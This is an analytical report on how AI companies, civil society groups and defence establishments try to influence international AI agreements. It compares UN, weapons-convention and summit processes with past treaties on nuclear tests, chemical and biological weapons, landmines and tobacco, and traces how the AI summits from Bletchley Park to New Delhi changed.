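# Who will shape international AI agreements: AI companies, civil society groups or the military?

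## Which talks on AI are under way, and who takes part?

In international agreements on artificial intelligence, governments commit to how they, and the companies and armed forces under their authority, will build and use AI. A few of these agreements are treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Most are declarations, resolutions or codes of conduct, which a government can abandon without breaking any law. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but AI in general is a newer subject. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

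Four kinds of talks on AI are under way: a series of AI summits, the United Nations' processes on civilian AI, several forums on military AI, and talks between the United States and China. AI companies, civil society and the military all try to shape the results. The three are not treated alike in any of the talks, and much of the contest is over who may take part in which ones.

### Three groups with blurred edges

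The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Civil society organisations are non-governmental, non-profit bodies that campaign, research or litigate in the public interest. One example is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. A country's defence establishment consists of its defence ministry, its armed forces, and the officials and contractors who work for them.

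Many people and organisations fit more than one definition. Several frontier labs sell their models to defence ministries, which makes them defence contractors as well as companies. An engineer who signs an open letter for slower AI development is campaigning, even if their employer lobbies against it. The Center on International Cooperation notes that by September 2026, calls to slow down were also coming from inside the industry. A think tank may be legally non-profit and depend on grants from companies or their founders. Such grants don't prove that donors dictate its advice, but they make its support for a company's position weaker evidence of independent agreement.

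In UN practice, "civil society" means much the same as "NGO" and may include industry and academia (Kumar and Pytlak, 2020, *NGO Participation in Multilateral and Multistakeholder Forums*). At UN meetings on the illicit trade in small arms, the arms lobby takes part under the same rules as disarmament charities. So when the UN says that "civil society" took part in talks, it may mean that companies did.

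Scientists are the hardest to classify. Some belong to none of the three groups, and some belong to one but also speak with the authority of a scientist. Max Tegmark, for example, is a machine learning specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. News reports on the weapons talks mention both roles.

### Why everyone else needs a state

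Only states sign treaties, with the European Union as the main exception. The Council of Europe (2024), the human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius. The convention is typical in that the Council's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft it may sign, but companies and charities may not.

Everyone else therefore either gets a government to put forward a proposal as its own or makes a separate arrangement that needs no treaty. Before the Geneva weapons conference of November 2026, campaigners wanted negotiations on binding rules, but seven governments, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, made the formal proposal to start them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Separate arrangements include Microsoft's cooperation agreement on AI and human rights with the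 Council of Europe (2026) and the White House Accord, a voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

Defence establishments have less need of either route, because they are part of the state. Their officials can sit in the national delegation, or object to a position before the diplomats leave home. This large advantage is almost invisible because, unlike a campaigner's speech, a defence ministry's objection to its own foreign ministry usually doesn't go into the record of a meeting.

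Whether an agreement is binding or voluntary also matters, but a binding treaty takes effect only once enough governments have signed it and then ratified it (formally consented to be bound). The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratifications, though twenty states had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The convention was therefore not in force two years after it opened for signature.

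Even if the convention enters into force, companies' obligations would still depend largely on each party's choices. Each party must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other private firms, it need only declare how it will "address risks", either by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Parties set up their own oversight bodies and report on themselves to a conference of the parties. There are no outside inspections, and a party may leave on a little over three months' notice.

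Voluntary agreements have even less legal force, but they are quick because no parliament has to ratify them. They are also the only kind a company can join in its own name, so frontier labs have a reason to like them besides not being legally bound.

### The four kinds of talks

| Talks | Who decides | Who else may speak | Who may only attend or send papers | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
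| AI summits | Governments, each choosing whether to endorse the text | Companies, scientists and campaigners whom the host invites | Whoever the host admits on those terms | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody votes; two co-chairs write a summary | "All relevant stakeholders" | Nobody as a class | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | Its 40 members, on its reports | Outside experts whom the Panel consults | No fixed rule | No |
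| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Member states, one vote each | NGOs, in one 90-minute committee session a year | Industry, scientists and NGOs, when the UN asks for written views | No |
| CCW (weapons convention) | 128 state parties, by consensus | Observers such as the Red Cross; NGOs by invitation | NGOs without an invitation | Yes, for states that ratify a new protocol |
| REAIM (military AI summits) | Governments, each choosing whether to endorse the text | Invited militaries, companies, researchers and campaigners | Whoever the host admits on those terms | No |
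| US-China talks | The two governments | Whoever they bring | Nobody by right | Only if both governments agree that it should |

Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted **AI summits** since 2023. The host government decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of a declaration. There is no formal vote, but a government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign it. No standing rule admits or excludes anyone, so each host can change the balance between labs and campaigners through its invitations. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the AI work of the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, run alongside the summits and are also voluntary.

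**The UN's civilian processes.** The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up two bodies. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and it meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Each meeting produces a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the process as led by member states, and the resolution supports that description. It requires the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to seek "common understandings on priority areas" through intergovernmental consultations. Companies and NGOs can speak in the plenary and submit their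 views, but only governments can agree on the common understandings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selects candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, whether with a frontier lab or a university, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The resolution also invites companies and foundations to help pay for both bodies if they make their contributions public.

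The Security Council is the UN organ that can bind every member state, and each of its five permanent members holds a veto. It held a briefing on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026, under a French presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Because the United States holds a veto, a binding Council decision on frontier AI looks unlikely.

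The oldest military talks on AI are in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose add-on protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists all parties to the treaty as members of the group, and other states, international organisations, civil society and academia may attend. The group works by consensus, as did the November 2026 conference that extended the talks to 2028. Each of the 128 parties is therefore a veto player, able to block an agreement alone.

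NGOs have few formal rights in the CCW. Under the draft rules of procedure that the United Nations circulated for the treaty's 2006 review conference, they may attend public meetings, receive documents and submit papers at their own cost. They may speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Working groups generally meet in private. But when Kumar and Pytlak surveyed the expert group's actual practice in 2020, NGOs could speak in nearly any session.

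But NGOs' access is easy to attack because it rests on custom. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless each NGO spoke only once, informally, and after states had finished all their substantive business. Many governments objected, including the United States. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the dispute took up most of the first of three days and that states held the rest of the meeting informally. Russia repeated the demand in a working paper to the United Nations (2025). Varella writes for a disarmament campaign and is not neutral, but the Russian paper confirms the terms. Private meetings may be a bigger obstacle for NGOs. In 2023 states discussed only in private what the expert group should work on for the next three years, according to Reaching Critical Will, the campaign's monitoring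 project.

States can get round the veto by going to the General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states voted for one urging the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such a resolution shows where most governments stand but does not oblige any of them to act. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, gives NGOs only one 90-minute session a year, though anyone with a UN pass can sit in on its meetings and talk to delegates in the corridor.

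The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which covers military AI beyond autonomous weapons, illustrates how states rank above other participants in these talks. It asked the Secretary-General for a report summarising states' views. Industry, scientists, the Red Cross and civil society could also submit views, but these went into the annex in their original language.

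The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since 2023, work much like the AI summits. Defence officials, companies, researchers and campaigners attend, but only governments decide whether to endorse the closing document.

**The US-China talks** have the fewest participants. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold the SI Dialogue on advanced AI ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI). The Center on International Cooperation also describes a "narrow" deal between them on AI incidents. Nobody outside the two governments has a right to a seat, to speak or to submit a paper. Companies and generals who want to influence the talks have to go through one of the two governments.

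### The military exemption

Governments deliberately separated the civilian talks from the military ones, through clauses that leave defence or national security uses of AI outside an agreement or a forum's mandate.

Under the resolution behind the UN's Panel and Dialogue, the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". The same clause adds that neither the resolution nor the work of the two bodies deals with military AI. This limit developed over several drafts. In one June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy from which the two bodies come. In the next draft, the resolution itself was to "focus" on non-military AI and "not touch" military development or use. By the 17 July draft, the limit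 covered any future activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted it in that form, without a vote, on 26 August.

Under the June wording, a scientist on the Panel could have argued that nothing stopped the Panel from assessing military AI. After the change, that argument is very hard to make, though the sentence is in the preamble and not among the numbered decisions. The drafts are evidence that somebody cared a good deal about the exemption, but they don't identify the delegations behind the change.

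The Council of Europe's convention has two such clauses. Article 3(4) states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Article 3(2), on national security, is softer. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its security interests, but may do so, and those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption depends on the activity rather than on who carries it out, as Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out, so a private contractor doing security work can come under it. A third exemption, unrelated to the military, covers research on systems not yet available for use and clearly suits AI developers.

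The European Commission (2025) traces the defence clause to the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. It would therefore be a mistake to read the clause as a victory for today's military lobbyists.

The EU AI Act is a law, not an international agreement, but the EU will use it to apply the convention to private companies. Article 2(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells one model to hospitals and to an army, the hospitals' use stays under the Act. The official justification, in *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international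 law. Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, reports that negotiators settled the clause in the last stage of the talks on the Act, and doubts that anyone can cleanly separate national security from ordinary public security.

The military forums, in turn, exclude civilian AI. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI states that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

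Together these clauses do much to determine which talks each of the three groups attends. A defence ministry has little reason to fight over the Global Dialogue, since the mandate already contains the exemption it would most want. The labs and the digital-rights groups meet at the Dialogue and the AI summits. The Geneva weapons talks draw different participants. For the expert group's 2026 sessions, UNODA lists working papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross and an NGO called the Human Flag Association. It also lists side events by Stop Killer Robots and several research institutes, including one event held jointly with Canada's defence department. No AI company is listed as submitting a paper or hosting an event. The exemption gives frontier labs little reason to attend, but it is probably not the only reason for their absence, since they don't think of themselves as weapons makers.

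The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* that the two European exemptions would together leave "a huge regulatory gap", though it granted that some rules would still apply to military systems. Defenders of the exemptions can reply that military AI has its own forums. That reply is fair for autonomous weapons, because the CCW could in principle produce a binding protocol, but it is weak for other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis or planning, because the dedicated forums for those, REAIM and the General Assembly, can't bind anyone.

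## How is influence over a treaty measured, and what do past treaties show?

Attendance is a poor measure of influence. A defence ministry can stay away from the Global Dialogue and still get the outcome it wants, because of the military exemption. A company can speak at every summit without affecting the result. It is also unclear what it would mean for one group to "dominate", because the word covers at least five kinds of power and a group may have one without the others.

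| Kind of power | What it lets a group do | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Decide which problems and options negotiators discuss at all | That they agree on anything |
| Access | Meet negotiators, see drafts and comment on them | That anyone listens |
| Expertise | Supply facts and wording that negotiators lack | That governments want an agreement |
| Veto | Stop an agreement or empty it of effect | That others accept the group's own plan |
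| Control of implementation | Decide how strictly the rules apply after signature | That the rules cover the right things |

### Where influence comes from

Access and expertise are the easiest sources of influence to study, because researchers can ask about them. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 423 NGOs, including business associations, that worked with the UN, its environment programme or one of three regional bodies. Each rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. Access was the most consistent source of influence. The expected rating was about 1.6 points higher at the UN, and more than 3 points higher elsewhere, for NGOs with many opportunities to take part than for those with none. At the UN, NGOs that regularly supplied expertise or information about the people affected also rated their impact about 2.3 points higher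 than those that supplied none.

Larger staffs and public campaigns made no systematic difference. One French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message is useless unless it can fit into the diplomatic process.

These results suggest that money brings less influence at the UN than one might expect. But the survey compared NGOs only with one another, not with governments or companies the size of Google. The NGOs also rated their own impact, and those that diplomats often invite may overrate it because of the invitations.

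Structural power is influence that comes from controlling something others depend on. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described how private firms have this kind of power in a market economy. Firms decide where to invest, and governments need the investment because voters want jobs. Officials therefore avoid policies that might drive it away, even if firms never meet or lobby them. Armed forces also have structural power, since governments depend on them for defence.

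Structural power has limits. Democracies have still taxed and regulated business a great deal, as *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) points out.

The best-known definition of NGO influence comes from Betsill and Corell's *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), which says that NGOs have influence when they intentionally pass on information that changes what negotiators do. This test is demanding and useful. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental groups, cite Betsill and Corell's complaint that researchers often mistake access, activity or resources for influence. But the definition leaves out structural power, so it would not count the influence of a company whose silence worries a finance minister, or of a general whose objections a diplomat anticipates.

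Another approach is to ask what each group is good at. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, place dozens of schemes for regulating business on a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at the corners. A scheme sits closer to a group's corner the larger that group's share in running it. They argue that good regulation needs expertise, the capacity to carry it out, independence from the firms it regulates, and some claim to represent the public. Firms have expertise and managers but no independence. NGOs are more independent and can mobilise opinion, but they know less about business, and critics often ask whom they represent. States have authority but limited information about what firms do.

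If that is right, no group can regulate well alone. But the triangle mostly maps voluntary schemes and leaves out treaties, which reach firms only through national law. It also has no corner for the military, which it counts as part of "states". That is a serious gap for AI, because a country's defence ministry and foreign ministry may want different agreements. The White House Accord would sit on the side between states and firms. NGOs distrusted earlier schemes on that side, such as the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code for companies, because critics of business had little part in them.

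### How to measure it

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods. The simplest is to ask people who they think has influence, but their answers reflect reputations and grievances as much as facts. On European trade policy, NGOs complained that business was too powerful, while business lobbyists complained about the NGOs.

The second method, preference attainment, compares what a group asked for with what governments agreed. Imagine a scale for inspections of AI developers, from 0 (none) to 1 (any site at any time). A group wants 0.2 and the agreement ends up at 0.3. Its attainment is

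1 − |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.9

which looks like an almost complete victory. But if governments would have chosen 0.3 without the group, its influence was zero and it was merely lucky. If they would have chosen 0.8 without it, the group moved the result by 0.5. Attainment is 0.9 in both cases.

Nobody can observe the agreement that governments would have reached without the group. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall use a substitute that is easier to estimate, namely what would have happened with no agreement at all:

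success = |x − r| − |x − o|

Here *x* is what the group wants, *r* is the result without an agreement, and *o* is the actual outcome. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 100, group A wants 20, group B wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Both groups are 15 points from what they wanted. But if *r* is 20, A has lost 15 points and B has gained 15. The choice of measure can therefore change the findings, as *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) also showed. Comparing the outcome with *r* still measures success rather than influence, as Dür and colleagues acknowledge, because B might have gained those points without doing anything.

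The study applied the formula to 112 disputed issues in 70 EU proposals. About 65% of citizen groups gained ground, compared with 39% of business actors. Business did better when interest groups disagreed less, which is some evidence that quiet negotiations favour companies. But the study covered only proposals that the European Commission had already published, so it would have missed anything that business had kept off the agenda.

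Preference attainment can also underrate vetoes. Dür describes an analysis of the 1992 climate convention in which the United States scored lower on influence than the EU or Japan. That score seems too low, because the United States had kept binding emission targets out of the treaty. Dür suspects the result arose because the method penalises actors with extreme positions.

The third method is process tracing, or reconstructing who changed which text and when. The researcher establishes what a group wanted beforehand, finds its contacts with negotiators, checks whether the text changed afterwards, and looks for other explanations for any change. Drafts and dated memoranda are the best evidence, since people misremember their own importance. Researchers usually can't establish everything, such as who asked for the UN's military exemption.

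Dür argues that process tracing tends to underestimate influence because it misses secret lobbying, and that preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Using both methods therefore makes sense.

### The 1963 test ban: a price for military support

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Campaigners and scientists had helped to put testing on the political agenda in the 1950s by publicising radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Many of them wanted a ban on all tests, but the three governments had negotiated for five years without agreeing on one.

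The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. They argued in a memorandum to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the Soviet Union could secretly carry out tests too small to detect, while the United States would give up important weapons. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban that left out underground tests. A week later President Kennedy met McNamara and the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, in private. On a tape of the meeting, described by the Acronym Institute (2007), Kennedy discusses the Chiefs' opposition and the coming debate in Congress. So he was worrying about their support before his negotiator had left for Moscow.

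The new proposal removed one of the Chiefs' main objections. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), dated 16 July, records their view that a ban permitting underground tests didn't need on-site inspections. After the signing they reviewed the treaty afresh, setting aside their former positions, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 12 August. They supported it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

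- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere
- better detection of other countries' tests

Taylor told the Senate that the Chiefs supported the treaty, although Time reported that some senators were uneasy about how the Chiefs had reached that position. Time also reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the US nuclear bombers and missiles, told senators that the treaty was not in the country's interests. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

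The treaty contains none of the four safeguards. The Chiefs probably weren't the main cause of the exception for underground tests either, since the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban required, and Washington had offered a partial ban before. But the Chiefs' resistance made a complete ban harder to get through the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes.

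The Chiefs most clearly influenced how the treaty was implemented. In a speech preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one senator said the government had promised to keep its nuclear superiority through intensive underground testing. Later State Department records describe plans for new underground techniques and for tests that would keep the country ready to resume atmospheric testing. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after the treaty.

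The campaigners got much of what they wanted on fallout and little on the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls the treaty a public health success but says it made underground testing routine. A single attainment score would hide this difference, and would depend heavily on which goal the scorer thought campaigners cared about more.

### Chemical and biological weapons: two industries, two results

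The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans a whole class of weapons. It also requires civilian chemical plants to accept inspections, because some ingredients of ordinary products, such as ink, can be used to make poison gas. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, but their American, European and Japanese associations worked with the negotiators. Industry representatives publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, and their advice helped settle which plants would have to report and how inspectors would protect confidential data.

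The US Chemical Manufacturers Association then lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The association had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are complying. PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, opposed routine visits to plants, arguing that visitors could learn valuable secrets. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch cheats.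 The negotiations collapsed and never resumed in that form.

PhRMA did extremely well on preference attainment, but its influence is less certain because the US government had other reasons to refuse the protocol. The government didn't want foreigners to inspect its biodefence programmes. Verification was also harder than for chemical weapons, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of a pathogen and then destroy the evidence. The Bush administration might well have rejected the protocol even if the drug companies had supported it. Similarly, the chemical industry was only partly responsible for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also owed a lot to the end of the Cold War and to horror at Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s.

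The two industries faced different incentives. Chemical companies expected a treaty with or without their help, had a reputation to repair, and would lose trade if their country stayed out. Drug companies had more to fear from a leaked secret and faced no penalty if the protocol failed. Both had expertise that negotiators needed, and their decision to use it to make inspections workable or to argue against them depended largely on what they expected to happen if they refused to help.

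### The landmine ban: fast, strong and incomplete

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first focused on the CCW, the same consensus forum where governments now discuss autonomous weapons. In May 1996, CCW members agreed to tighten the rules on mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a complete ban before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first drafts, and campaigners commented on the text and helped recruit governments.

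The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. This was crucial because the United States could no longer veto a treaty that lacked the changes it wanted, including an exception for mines in Korea and a delay of several years. It failed to get them and pulled out, and the other states adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 states signed it.

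Process tracing supports the campaigners' claim that they led in setting the agenda, and they had unusually good access to the talks. But they still needed Canada to call the meetings and Austria to draft the treaty. The campaigners also had an easier target than most disarmament campaigns, because many retired officers doubted that anti-personnel mines were useful enough to justify the civilian deaths they caused.

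The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty because its text was strong. The countries that joined still destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The campaigners' attainment was close to 1 when measured by the treaty's text, but much lower when measured across all the world's armies.

It has also fallen over time. In March 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Finland said two weeks later that it planned to leave too. The five parliaments agreed, and all the withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. The governments said they needed every available means of defence against Russia. None of these countries' armies could stop the treaty in 1997, and Finland and Poland joined it only in 2012. Their defence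 ministries regained influence when the threat changed, because the treaty lets a country withdraw with six months' notice in peacetime. A country can't leave in the middle of an armed conflict, so a government that wants to be free of the treaty during a war has to withdraw before the war starts.

### The tobacco convention: keeping an industry at a distance

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in May 2003, treats the tobacco industry as an opponent. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests".

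Tobacco companies had plenty of structural power through taxes, farming and jobs. But US lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a committee of experts used these to show that companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme, partly through seemingly independent organisations. Health campaigners, who had formed an alliance to follow the treaty negotiations, could then cite the companies' own documents when arguing for a rule against industry interference. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines that advise governments to meet the industry only when necessary and openly, and to refuse partnerships with it.

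Article 5.3 reduces the tobacco industry's access but doesn't remove its structural power. It applies "in accordance with national law", which leaves governments considerable discretion, and it is hard to apply in states that own tobacco companies. China's delegation to the negotiations included officials from its state tobacco monopoly, so a rule against outside lobbying could hardly keep the industry out. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

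### What favoured each group

Defence establishments did best when the agreement needed the consent of a major military power, and they rarely had to write the text. Kennedy needed the Chiefs' testimony, so they could set conditions that still allowed him to sign. The landmine negotiators were willing to go ahead without the great powers, so they didn't have to make such concessions. Fear of war also helps the military, even decades after a treaty enters into force.

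Companies had the most influence when inspectors needed to enter their premises and only the companies knew how to make inspections practical. In the chemical case, this influence probably made a strict agreement possible, so it doesn't always weaken one. The danger is greater when companies can block an agreement without losing anything, as the drug companies could. Abbott and Snidal's triangle helps explain why industry advice is both useful and suspect, since the firms that know the most about a plant are also the ones under inspection.

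Campaigners did best when the harm was visible and they could demand something simple, such as a ban on one weapon. They also needed friendly governments and, for landmines, a forum where a majority could decide. This only partly fits Tallberg and colleagues' finding that public campaigns make little difference. Their survey covered the everyday work of international organisations, whereas the landmine and tobacco campaigns were exceptional. Campaigning may matter mostly before formal talks begin, by making governments willing to hold them.

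Four well-known cases can't show how often such influence occurs. Dür warns that case studies tend to overrepresent conflicts that attract much public attention, as these four did. Proposals that companies or generals blocked before anyone drafted them would be better evidence of agenda-setting, but they leave few records.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

No group in these cases was in the same position as a frontier AI lab. Tobacco companies didn't supply armies with anything essential, and by the 1990s chemical companies had little commercial interest in poison gas. Frontier labs build the technology, sell it to governments as well as the public, and know best how to test it. Governments that copied Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty would lose information they need, and proposals for verifying limits on AI generally depend on access to the labs' computing facilities. The chemical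 industry is a closer comparison, but its products were better understood and changed more slowly.

The subject of an AI agreement is also harder to define. A landmine is easy to identify, and a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive traces that other countries can detect. But the same AI model can help a doctor, a programmer and a military planner, and satellites can't show how it is being used. A ban on one use may therefore require checks on many harmless ones, which gives both companies and armed forces a reason to object. In this respect, AI is more like biological weapons than landmines.

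The landmine strategy of leaving out the great powers would work less well for AI. Under a treaty, 122 countries could clear their own minefields whether or not the United States joined. An agreement on the most capable AI models would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of their developers are. The strategy might work better for autonomous weapons, which many countries can build or buy, though the largest armies would again be free to ignore the rules.

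AI also changes faster than treaties are written. The test ban took five years to negotiate, and the failed biological protocol took more than six. Even the landmine treaty, which covered a weapon that had barely changed in decades, took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so negotiators who need the labs to explain the technology today will need them again before the text is finished. The labs' expertise therefore gives them more lasting influence over the process than the chemical companies had.

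## How did the lead change between the 2023 and 2026 AI summits?

Frontier labs took part in all four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. At the first, governments asked how to prevent catastrophes, but by the fourth they mostly wanted the labs to provide investment and access to the technology. Campaigners who warn of catastrophic risk had the most influence at the first two summits and less after that. Human rights groups had more chances to speak at the later summits but little more say over the declarations.

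The wording of the summit declarations gives a first idea of the change. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to "AI safety" in each declaration.

| Summit | Size | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | What companies offered | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
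| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 guests | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Access for government testers before release | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Selected guests, with leaders meeting online | 10 countries and the EU | China and India, among others | Safety frameworks and risk thresholds | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and the United Kingdom | Mainly investment | 6 |
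| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 600,000, including the public | About 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | 0 |

The count is a rough measure, because the declarations differ in length and the Bletchley meeting had "AI Safety" in its name. But the companies' promises changed in the same direction.

### Bletchley Park: catastrophic risk and testing

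Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted a small meeting on the most capable models. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said beforehand that ministers, company heads, academics and civil society would attend in roughly equal numbers, which meant "very tough choices about invitations", DIGIT reported. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests 27 other governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 bodies under "academia and civil society". Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

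Civil society outnumbered industry on those figures, but many of the 46 were universities, and one was a British government research agency. Another, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments six months later as an AI company. The campaigners present ranged from the Future of Life Institute, which warns of catastrophe, to the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on discrimination. The list included no trade unions or defence ministries, though defence officials could have come with their national delegations. The companies included Palantir and Helsing, which sell AI to armed forces.

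Days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that Sunak had marginalised the people AI affects most. The British government replied that it had consulted widely. A minister told Parliament that officials had gathered the views of hundreds of British stakeholders, and the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the discussion as "broad and inclusive". Neither reply addressed who attended the decisive meetings. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) says that hosts have consistently reserved the second day of the summits for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants.

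In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Campaigners and scientists had wanted governments to say this, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Because the two groups agreed, the declaration can't show which had more influence.

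Governments and companies agreed that public institutes would test new models before release. Four major developers promised the UK's new AI Safety Institute access to their systems, but three had yet to provide it by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves".

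### Seoul: companies set their own limits

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. China sent officials, companies and researchers but signed neither text.

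The most important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. In extreme cases, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

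Each company chose its own thresholds. It would take advice from governments "as appropriate", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, though it was still expected to tell governments more. So companies had power because they controlled implementation, and governments had no agreed standard for judging the results.

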